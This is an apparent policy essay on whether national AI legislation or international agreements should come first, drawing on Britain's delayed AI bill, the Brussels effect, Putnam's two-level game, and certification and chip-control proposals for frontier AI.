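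The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to build political support for stronger powers. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the original version when it was introduced in July, according to Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). By December, Obernolte, who had led the bill with Trahan, was still talking to her but had not formally joined the revised version. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on a more modest requirement, that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

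None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California would keep its own law on frontier developers and would still need the means to enforce it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how the state is implementing that law, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. If California's officials find a good way to check whether a company follows its own framework, other governments can copy the method, though not the state's legal authority over the many developers based there.

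### Countries without developers

Most countries will never have a frontier laboratory to inspect. They need authority over the companies that sell and use AI within their borders, but not a licensing office with hundreds of engineers. If a hospital buys a foreign model that gives dangerous advice about medicines, the health regulator must be able to make the hospital stop using it. The regulator also needs reports of such failures, and at least a few people who can read a foreign institute's test results and judge whether they apply to local patients.

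Governments can pool some of this capacity. In Britain, the regulators of communications, competition, personal data and finance formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020 to share good practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that regulators with little digital experience would benefit from a central team of experts, since it would make no sense for each to hire its own.

The existing network of AI institutes shares methods but not powers. Countries can go further by sharing a regulator. The 27 members of the EU have given the Commission the task of supervising general-purpose models, so Malta does not need to evaluate them alone. Six small Caribbean states share an aviation regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. A shared AI regulator could afford better staff than any of its members, and it would be harder for a minister in one country to pressure. But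 the members would have to agree on what it may do and who pays for it, and each would need to recognise its decisions in national law.

A country can also rely on another country's assessments. Since January 2024 Britain's medicines regulator has been able to rely on approvals by trusted counterparts, such as those in the United States and Japan, when deciding whether to license a drug. A small country could pass a law allowing the sale of a frontier model only if a recognised foreign authority had approved it. That would save it most of the cost of testing. It would still need officials to check that the model on sale was the one the foreign authority had examined, and courts that could punish a company for selling a different one.

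Relying on another country's tests also carries risks. A foreign tester may have checked for biological dangers but not for how the model behaves in the borrowing country's language. It may also be unable to share a developer's confidential results, and its priorities can change with an election. The future of the American institute was uncertain when Trump returned to office in 2025, even though dozens of companies had urged Congress to keep it. His administration then renamed it CAISI, removing "safety" from its title. A country that relied on it would have had no say in these changes, and would have needed either a second source of tests or enough staff of its own to notice if the work became less useful.

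## Whether a country needs rules at home to have influence abroad

A government has influence abroad when other governments or companies do something they would not have done without it. National rules might bring influence in two ways. Other governments may follow a state that has already bound itself, because its advice seems credible. Companies may also follow one country's rules everywhere if that is cheaper than making a separate product for that country, and whether it is cheaper depends on the size of the country's market. A small country with an admired law could therefore influence other governments but not companies, while a country with a large market could change products around the world even if every other government disliked its rules.

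### The credibility argument

The Ada Lovelace Institute claimed that agreements on AI need national regulation, and concluded that the credibility of Britain's bid for leadership "therefore rests on" its domestic regime. This conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that governments discount advice from a state that does not follow it. Hosting negotiations does not require setting an example at home. Switzerland, for example, hosts them on many subjects without first passing a model law on each.

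The Institute gave one example of how Britain could lose credibility. A data protection bill then before Parliament would have loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Institute thought that weakening these protections while AI was spreading would undermine both the government's plans for AI safety and its standing as a leader.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. It thought the AI bill it had asked for would "help, not hinder" Sunak's ambition to make Britain a leader in AI governance. It warned that without such a bill, the EU's law could become the default. That argument is mostly about whose rules companies and governments adopt first, so it depends more on market reach than on credibility.

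But researchers from Cambridge and Valencia had told the committee that Britain could act as a bridge between different regulatory systems. A go-between needs the trust of both sides, which might be harder to keep if Britain had a distinctive law of its own.

Economists would treat a national law as a signal, which persuades people only if it is harder to send for someone who does not mean it. Suppose foreign officials think there is a 50% chance that a government seriously intends to restrain its developers. If 80% of serious governments would pass a strong law and only 20% of the others would, seeing the law raises the officials' estimate to 80%, and seeing no law lowers it to 20%. But if the law is so mild that 70% of the unserious governments would pass it too, seeing it raises the estimate to only about 53%. A declaration that every government signs does not change the estimate.

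On this reasoning, the bill the committee wanted might have persuaded few people. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes the bill as a modest proposal that would essentially have put the government's existing principles into law.

### Britain's promised law

The King's Speech of November 2023 contained no AI bill. The government replied to the committee on 16 November, two weeks after the summit. According to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary of the reply by the law firm Wiggin, ministers repeated Sunak's case for learning about AI before legislating. They named the summit and the new AI Safety Institute among their sources of evidence, so Britain's international work had become a reason to delay a national law.

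The committee published its final report on 28 May 2024 (UK Parliament, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*), six days after Sunak called a general election. It addressed its conclusions to whoever won (Lewis Silkin, *Governing the ungovernable*, 2024). The committee had earlier asked for a bill in the next session, but now asked only that the government "stand ready" to introduce one (quoted in Wiggin, *Governance of AI*).

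Labour won the election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in its first King's Speech but did not name a bill. In January 2025 it agreed with the committee that AI-specific legislation was needed and said it would soon publish a consultation on its proposals, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

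Seventeen months later, peers were still asking when the consultation would begin. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, put the question to the minister in a House of Lords debate on 4 June (Hansard, 2026). Lord Watson, another Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped binding rules for developers in favour of regulating AI at the point of use. He thought Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public because of its dangerous capabilities, showed that serious risks begin during development.

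The pressure increased that autumn, when Andy Burnham was Prime Minister. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation and, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), examined gaps in protection before and after companies put AI systems into use. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British rules, including no statutory powers to gain access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system.

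In a September letter to the chair of the business committee, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). In an openDemocracy article, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) said the government was presenting itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far its own rules should go.

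The government may gain some powers over AI through another law. On 12 October it said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI threats, including systems that escape human oversight, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Within days the government proposed a new clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that an AI developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and punish it for refusing, wherever it was based. Smith opposed the clause, partly because Parliament had little time to examine it.

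This would be national regulation, potentially quite strong, but it would reach developers through the services that depend on them. A model that no essential service used could fall outside it. Burnham accepted that the bill did not fully address the wider challenges of AI. He told the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and his government had no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His Labour government thus had much the same order of priorities as Sunak's government had at the time of Bletchley, three years earlier.

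### What Britain achieved without one

The summit itself is the best evidence against the credibility argument. Britain had no AI law, yet Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister, spoke from the same stage at Bletchley Park, and both countries joined the Declaration. Britain's close relationship with Washington, its scientists and its willingness to invite China despite objections at home seem to have mattered more than domestic rules.

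Bringing governments together is a limited kind of influence, however. Being copied is better evidence, and some of them did later copy Britain in one respect. The United States announced its own AI safety institute within a week of Sunak's announcement, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up similar bodies over the next 13 months. Some might have done so anyway, but the pattern fits a broader version of the credibility argument, in which governments follow what a state has done at home more readily than what it recommends. Britain had spent money and hired experts, and other countries copied that.

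The institute also gave Britain access that larger countries lacked. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords in June 2026 that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. He still wanted a law, because a future government could close the institute overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent statutory body, which would show other countries that the British commitment was permanent. The bill would have sent a stronger signal than a policy announcement, because a later government would need Parliament's consent to reverse it.

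In a speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) used a historical example to defend building institutions. Early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports hiring experts, but an Act of Parliament gave the inspectors of 1833 the right to enter mills, while the AI Security Institute still has to ask for access.

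By December, ministers were arguing that a law would reduce Britain's influence. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He feared that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it imposed a legal duty, and he opposed compulsory independent tests before release. Officials also worried that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin 2026).

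Smith cites figures that allow a rough check of this fear. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. In the EU, which has the AI Act, the figure was 11%. Britain has no such law, so something else must explain much of the problem in both places, perhaps data protection rules or the smaller size of their markets. If the AI Act caused the whole four-point difference, it affected one release in 25. That would do real harm, particularly to people defending computer networks against attackers who already have the new model, but it is far from losing access to frontier AI. A similar law could affect more releases in Britain because its market is smaller than the EU's.

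Reynolds also said that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Britain has at least one company to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its American parent could move work elsewhere.

Burnham's plans for 2027 will test the credibility argument directly. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, and has presented itself as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. Burnham wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four safeguards he is seeking:

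- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Britain does not yet require developers to do the second or allow the third. Another G20 government could reasonably ask why it should impose duties that the host's business secretary has called counter-productive. Burnham could reply that he is asking everyone to move together, so that no country loses access by going first. That reply is consistent, but it gives other governments no evidence that Britain would do what it had agreed to do.

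### The American order of 2023

The United States made the opposite choice from Britain, which had just declined to regulate, when President Biden issued his executive order. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about the order at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day the summit opened. She made the credibility argument directly, saying that the United States intended its domestic measures to serve as a model for other countries. She also warned that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers and the public.

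It is hard to say how much the order added to American influence. Most of the leading developers were American, so other governments would have listened to the United States anyway. Harris also announced that 30 countries had joined an American declaration on the military use of AI. That had nothing to do with the new duties on companies, since the United States had launched the declaration in February.

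California, New York and South Korea later used one detail of the order in their own rules, its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU also chose a threshold based on computing, but set it at 10²⁵ operations, so it covers smaller models too. A clear, measurable rule can save other legislators a lot of work, whatever they think of the government that wrote it.

President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order had been a weaker signal than it looked, because the next president could revoke it on his own. The Commerce Department had proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them. A government that had copied the order to match American duties would have left its own developers with duties that their American rivals no longer had.

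The United States still had influence after the order ended. American opposition helped keep firm commitments out of later summit texts, and American developers still decided who saw new models first. A country that owns the technology can influence others with or without rules at home, though the direction of that influence may change. Credibility matters more to a country like Britain, which has less technology to withhold.

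In the Lords debate of June 2026, two days after Trump set up a system for vetting powerful AI models before release, two peers treated this US move back towards oversight as a reason for Britain to act. Baroness Alexander described the system as compulsory and asked whether Britain would do the same. Lord Taylor of Warwick described it as voluntary and wanted Britain to go further by making its own version compulsory.

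### How one market's rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. It describes how EU rules shape products and laws far outside Europe without any treaty. Bradford thinks a jurisdiction can do this if five conditions hold. It must have:

- a market too large for companies to give up
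- the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules
- the political will to make those rules stricter than others
- rules aimed at something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital
- products that companies cannot cheaply divide into a version for that market and a version for everyone else

Apple's response to two EU laws shows why the last condition matters. When the EU required phones to have a standard charging port, Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide, because making two kinds of phone would have been expensive. But Apple changed its software only for users in Europe when the EU required it to allow rival app stores.

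A simple calculation brings most of the conditions together. Let *R* be the profit a company makes in the regulated market and *K* the cost of meeting the rule there. Let *L* be the profit it would lose elsewhere by following the rule everywhere, and *D* the cost of keeping a separate version for the regulated market. The company follows the rule worldwide if

*L* < *D* and *K* + *L* < *R*.

If *D* is smaller than *L* and *K* + *D* is less than *R*, it makes two versions instead. If neither option is profitable, it leaves. The table uses invented figures in millions of euros.

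| Rule | *R* | *K* | *L* | *D* | The company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market regulates how developers train models | 400 | 40 | 20 | 300 | Follow the rule worldwide |
| Large market bans one feature of a finished product | 400 | 5 | 80 | 2 | Switch the feature off in that market |
| Small market regulates how developers train models | 50 | 40 | 20 | 300 | Leave the small market |

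Rules on training have the widest reach because retraining a model for one region is so expensive. They are also the rules most likely to drive developers out of a small market, as Reynolds fears. But a developer that already follows the same rule because a large market requires it would have little reason to leave, since complying in the small market would cost it almost nothing extra. A medium-sized country can therefore regulate more safely by copying a large market's rules than by going first, though this is not the kind of leadership the Commons committee had in mind.

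Bradford distinguishes between the de facto effect, in which companies adopt EU rules everywhere, and the de jure effect, in which governments copy the rules into their own law. The two can reinforce each other, because a company that already bears the cost of a rule may want its local rivals to bear it too.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected both effects for at least parts of the law. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely for large American technology companies whose products the draft classed as high-risk, such as software for choosing job applicants. They also concluded that if the EU's rules were likely to spread, their quality mattered to people outside Europe too.

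### What had spread by the end of 2026

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. About two dozen companies signed within weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the law. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

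The signatures show that most American developers wanted to stay in the European market, as the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence that the EU changed what companies do elsewhere. A safety framework normally covers a model wherever people use it, so improvements made to satisfy the EU should also benefit users in Brazil. But several signatories had such frameworks before the code existed. Meta's conduct shows the limits of the effect more clearly. In 2024 it said it would not release some new models in the EU because of uncertainty about European rules, choosing to give up part of the market and keep its product unchanged.

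Several American states have passed laws that resemble parts of the EU's.

| Jurisdiction | Year passed | Resemblance to EU rules | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Duties for "high-risk" AI that helps make decisions about jobs, loans and housing | Legislators postponed it before it took effect |
| California | 2025 | Frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Relies more on publication than on a regulator's judgement |
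| New York | 2025 | Frameworks and incident reports for frontier developers | Builds on California's law |
| South Korea | 2024 | Extra duties for "high-impact" AI, and labels on AI-generated content | Maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Vietnam | 2025 | Sorts AI systems by risk | Gives more weight to promoting a national industry |
| Japan | 2025 | Little beyond a general concern with risk | No penalties for companies |

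California's law and the EU code both require safety frameworks, but that does not prove that one copied the other. Developers had already promised at the Seoul summit to write such frameworks, so both may have drawn on that promise. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, did say that her state was building on California's law. California has some market reach and, unlike the EU, also has many of the developers on its territory.

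South Korea is a better example of the de jure effect, because its law shares the EU's basic idea of stricter duties for riskier uses. But Korea copied the EU's categories without strong penalties to enforce them. A fine of $20,000 would not deter a large developer even if the authorities caught every offence, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. Japan's choice shows that a rich democracy with close ties to Europe could decline the EU's model altogether.

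Meanwhile, the EU has delayed some of its own rules. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move them back. They are now due to start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and European businesses and the American government had been pressing for lighter rules. South Korea had followed the EU's approach, but its law took effect in January 2026, before the EU's main duties for high-risk systems.

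These delays affect the duties that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to produce the de facto effect, so nobody can yet tell whether their forecast was right. The EU did keep to its timetable for general-purpose models, and enforcement began in August 2026. The Commons committee's warning has come partly true, because European ideas have spread and most leading developers have accepted the EU's code. But three years after the committee wrote, no single law had become the world's default.

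A British rule may have spread abroad. Lord Black, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, told the Lords in June 2026 that Google had just promised publishers around the world more control over how it used their work. The promise came after Britain's Competition and Markets Authority imposed binding requirements on Google's search engine. Lord Black had an interest in the outcome, and Google was facing similar complaints elsewhere. But if his account is right, Britain, a medium-sized market, changed a global product by using powers that Parliament had already given to a regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, similarly argued in December that Parliament could still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

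## Which should come first, and how each can depend on the other

At the end of 2026 the British government wanted common international principles on AI before any further national legislation, while its critics in Parliament wanted the legislation first. Governments can also negotiate and legislate at the same time, or pass laws that take effect only when other countries act.

### Four possible orders

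A country that starts with national rules regulates its own market and developers, then draws on that experience in international negotiations. This works best when the country keeps most of the benefit of its own law, or when its companies adapt and then want their foreign rivals to face the same costs. In 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer. By 1986, an American industry group supported international limits on CFCs.

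National rules are a poor starting point when a country would lose a lot by acting alone. A country that slows its developers while others do not may lose business and still face the danger from AI developed elsewhere. Countries may also write conflicting laws, then defend them in negotiations because their companies have already paid to comply.

Putting the agreement first avoids both problems. States settle on common rules, and each parliament then enacts them knowing that others have promised to do the same. But the national law may never follow. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set new limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. American negotiators accepted such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, that December, and no president ever sent it to the Senate for approval.

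When a country works on regulation and an international agreement in parallel, its lawmakers can borrow definitions from the negotiations before committing to different ones, and its negotiators can learn roughly what parliament will accept. But ministers can also use each process as an excuse to delay the other, by telling parliament to wait for the talks, as the British government did after Bletchley, and telling foreign governments that parliament has not yet decided.

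Finally, a country can pass a conditional law, whose restrictions take effect only once other countries adopt comparable ones. The EU did something like this in climate policy when it promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. A conditional AI law would let a regulator hire staff and companies prepare, without the risk of the country being the only one to restrain its developers, which is its worst outcome in the two-state game.

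The EU never moved to 30%. Whether other countries' efforts are "comparable" is a matter of opinion, so a government that regrets its offer can always conclude that others have not done enough. Careless drafting can also produce a deadlock. If country A's law starts only when country B's is in force, and B's starts only when A's is, neither ever starts. Drafters can avoid this by making each law depend on the other's passage rather than its entry into force, with both taking effect on the same later date. Each country still needs a way to check that the other is enforcing its law.

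### Negotiating with two audiences

Governments can't freely choose whether international agreements or national regulation comes first, because their negotiators have to satisfy foreign partners and lawmakers at home at the same time. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) answered "Both, sometimes" to the question of whether domestic politics determines international relations or the reverse. He thought it was fruitless to debate that question and more useful to ask when and how each affects the other.

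The 1978 economic summit at Bonn, Putnam's opening example, shows about the best that the parallel order can achieve. West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Many people in each country opposed their own government's promise. But some officials in each government already wanted the policy, and foreign pressure helped them win the argument at home. Putnam thought neither the pressure nor the domestic support would have been enough alone.

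The central idea is the "win-set", the range of deals that the people who must ratify an agreement would accept. Ratification can be a formal vote or informal consent, such as that of an industry that could block the policy in practice. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Rules on frontier AI could be ranked by strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban). At 2, developers must report large training runs. At 4, they must test their own models, and at 5, outsiders must test the models before release. At 8, developers need a government licence before training. If Country A's legislature would accept anything from 2 to 5, and Country B's, which fears accidents more, would accept 4 to 8, then a deal is possible only from 4 to 5, between compulsory self-testing and compulsory outside testing.

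Existing national law can move these limits in either direction. The table changes one thing at a time, with invented numbers.

| Situation | A accepts | B accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country has a law | 2 to 5 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 5 |
| A already has a law at 5, and its companies want foreign rivals to bear the same costs | 4 to 7 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 7 |
| A has a weak law at 3, and its government has promised companies nothing stricter | 2 to 3 | 4 to 8 | None |
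| B has a strict law at 7 and will not weaken it | 2 to 5 | 7 to 8 | None |
| A has no law, but its constitution requires a two-thirds vote, and cautious members will go no higher than 3 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 8 | None |

A national law can make further steps, such as a treaty, easier because companies will already have testers and procedures. It can also make them harder if passing it used up the political will for anything more. The effect depends on how the law came about. Legislators who passed a weak law to satisfy industry will probably resist a treaty that reopens it, while those who passed it as a first step may welcome one.

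Country B's strict law closes the overlap only if the treaty would make both countries' rules identical. If the treaty sets a minimum, B can keep its law at 7 and sign a treaty at 5. B would rather have A's rules at 5 than have A unregulated, though B's companies may complain that A's face looser rules. Countries that expect to negotiate later can therefore legislate now with less risk if they aim for a treaty that sets minimum standards.

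A country's constitution can make it hard to join a treaty. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one even if the other 66 support it. A president can avoid the Senate by making a less formal agreement, but the next president can abandon it more easily.

Lawmakers also compare a deal with what they expect if the talks fail. Putnam argued that the less they would lose from failure, the fewer deals they will accept. A legislature that already has a law it likes can therefore be selective, but a serious accident involving AI could, within days, widen the range of deals lawmakers in both countries would accept.

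A narrow range can even be an advantage in bargaining. If A's legislators pass a motion against anything above 4, A's negotiator can truthfully say that 4 is the limit, and B has to accept 4 or go without a deal. But if B's legislators then insist on at least 5, the two countries lose a deal that both wanted.

### Certifying countries

The plan that Trager and colleagues published in 2023 was to make international trade depend on national regulation. It starts at home and then goes back and forth between national and international steps:

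1. Countries with advanced developers begin to regulate them.
2. Their regulators help other countries set up similar bodies, by sharing methods and lending experts.
3. A group of states founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which writes minimum standards together with regulators and companies.
4. Each member puts the standards into national law.
5. The IAIO checks whether the law is on the books and whether the regulator can enforce it. If so, it certifies the country.
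6. Members refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they can also stop exporting advanced chips to them.
7. After some years, a country must apply these trade restrictions itself in order to keep its own certificate.

For the fourth step, Trager and colleagues sketched a system with separate licences for individual models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. The suggested threshold for models was low, about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4, and regulators would adjust it over time.

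Suppose a certified country stops enforcing its licences in order to attract developers, and the IAIO withdraws its certificate. A local company that sells accounting software built on a locally trained model can no longer sell it in member countries, even if the company did nothing wrong. The company therefore has a reason to lobby its government for stricter enforcement.

The last step is meant to solve an old difficulty with sanctions. Punishing another country usually harms the one that does it, so each member hopes that somebody else will. Under the IAIO, a member that keeps trading with an uncertified country risks losing its own certificate, so enforcement happens unless members make an effort to stop it. Trager and colleagues admitted that this arrangement would take more political will to set up, and that if a few large markets left, others might follow until it weakened or collapsed.

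Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on their behalf, which would save them the cost of a technical agency. The home state would still impose the penalties.

Leaving inspections to national regulators keeps developers' methods from foreign inspectors, but one objection is that the standards themselves can reveal secrets. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing, the threshold should fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, but explaining the change would reveal to rivals that the discovery exists. A government could recommend the new threshold without giving its reasons, but Trager and colleagues expected this to persuade fewer people.

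An excluded country could also complain that the import ban breaks world trade law. Trade agreements allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, unless they are a disguised way of favouring domestic industry. Trager and colleagues thought that restrictions based on an international standard would probably pass if they reduced the risks and no milder measure was reasonably available. Enforcing the ban would be harder than defending it legally. Customs officers can stop physical goods, but software arrives over the internet, and nobody can easily tell which AI model helped to write it.

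A more serious problem is that the United States, where the first step matters most, has not taken it. Trager and colleagues presumed in 2023 that countries with advanced developers were starting to regulate them, but at the end of 2026 the United States still had no federal statute on frontier developers. If the IAIO opened now and applied its own test honestly, it would have to refuse the United States a certificate. Members would then have to ban products that contain most of the world's leading models, which could hurt their own businesses at least as much as American ones. They would probably lower the standard or drop the ban.

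Defenders of the plan could reply that a smaller group can start with standards its members already meet and let the United States join later. Trager and colleagues also suggested starting small, because a smaller club may make a wider agreement easier to reach. That reply is fair for Europe and its trading partners, but the plan still depends on American law because the United States can ignore most trade pressure.

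### Belfield's plan for chips

Belfield's proposal also starts with national law but relies on access to chips as the main incentive. Governments would gradually extend duties that already exist in some form. A developer that now tells the government about a large training run would later have to show that the run was acceptably safe, and might eventually need approval before starting it. Governments would set stricter rules against theft, audit the largest data centres, and decide whether a tested model could go on sale. A company that refused to take part would not be allowed to accumulate the chips it needed.

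Governments would then harmonise their rules through the network of AI institutes and the summits, and later through an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would promote AI as well as guard against its dangers, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. Under the final part, a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country without a certified regime.

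| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| What the international body checks | Countries' laws and regulators | National regimes, and also companies' projects and data centres |
| Cost of staying outside | Lost markets for products containing AI, and possibly lost access to chips | Lost access to the most advanced chips |
| Countries whose cooperation is essential | Those with the largest markets | Those that make the chips and the machines for producing them |
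| Technical weakness | Software crosses borders unseen | Developers may come to need fewer chips |

Restricting chips has some advantages over restricting software. Belfield points out that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make the most advanced chips or the equipment for them. New generations arrive so quickly that a country cannot stay at the frontier by stockpiling old ones. The restriction would also be narrow, since these chips are roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced.

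Governments would need to know where the chips went. Belfield proposes a registry that could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. Chips could later answer a coded signal, and the delay would show whether a chip was where its owner said. If a chip supposedly in Europe took slightly too long to reply, somebody might have moved it.

Restrictions on chips become less effective if developers find ways to train powerful models with far less computing, or to spread the work over many small sites. Belfield acknowledges that the plans would then be much less attractive. Restrictions also give a country a strong reason to smuggle chips or make its own. Belfield replies that American export controls already create these incentives, and that smuggling had so far been small relative to the whole market. But Belfield wrote that in September 2024,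 and a restriction meant to last for decades would give the country much more time to find ways around it.

Countries that buy many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it if countries that already have the technology told them what laws to pass. Critics of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty make the same complaint. The complaint would be weaker if the agency actually shared the benefits of AI, as its charter would require.

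China is the hardest case. Belfield expected that the agency would probably begin with American allies and leave China out, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and fear of espionage. An agency without China can harmonise rules among allies but does little about a race between the two leading powers. Belfield's chips agreement offers a partial answer. Existing controls deny China the best chips whatever it does at home, whereas the agreement would let it regain access in return for safeguards that others could verify. China would then have a reason to regulate AI at home.

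In September 2024, Belfield wrote that frontier regulation was already government policy in the United States, because President Biden's order was still in force. Both plans therefore relied on national regulation, part of which was lost when the order was revoked after the election. An international body built in those years would have outlasted the order, but it would have had nothing to certify in an important member country.

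### Proposals to slow development in 2026

These questions became more urgent in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

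The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that every company and every country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to the logic of the two-state game. The letter did not request a national law, but some of the tools would need one, because a government cannot rely on voluntary reports of computing use if the reports are meant to limit that use. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

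Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted national law to do much more. In September he had proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) reports that major developers backed his call but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

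*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic said it had begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily.

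This plan depends on diplomacy. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and produce three generations of models a year, each followed by a 75-day wait. If the Chinese developers do not slow down, the waits use up 225 days of the roughly 270-day lead in a year, leaving about six weeks. This overstates the loss, because developers would keep working during the waits. Still, a country that starts a national speed limit of this kind on its own probably cannot keep it for many years without an international agreement.

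Amodei would keep the export controls, which slow China's progress and so preserve the lead. But the controls also make the offer of talks less convincing. Many people in China saw the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to stay ahead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Belfield would trade access to chips for verified safeguards, whereas Amodei would not negotiate over it. Amodei's approach is safer if China would break any agreement, but Belfield's is better if China might keep one.

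The critics concentrated on who was making the proposal. Responding to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The November essay partly meets this objection by calling for legislation, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

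A market leader can gain from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. That is a good reason to examine where the thresholds are set and who appoints the evaluators, but a weaker reason to reject compulsory testing itself, because the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups with no models to sell asked for much the same thing in 2023.

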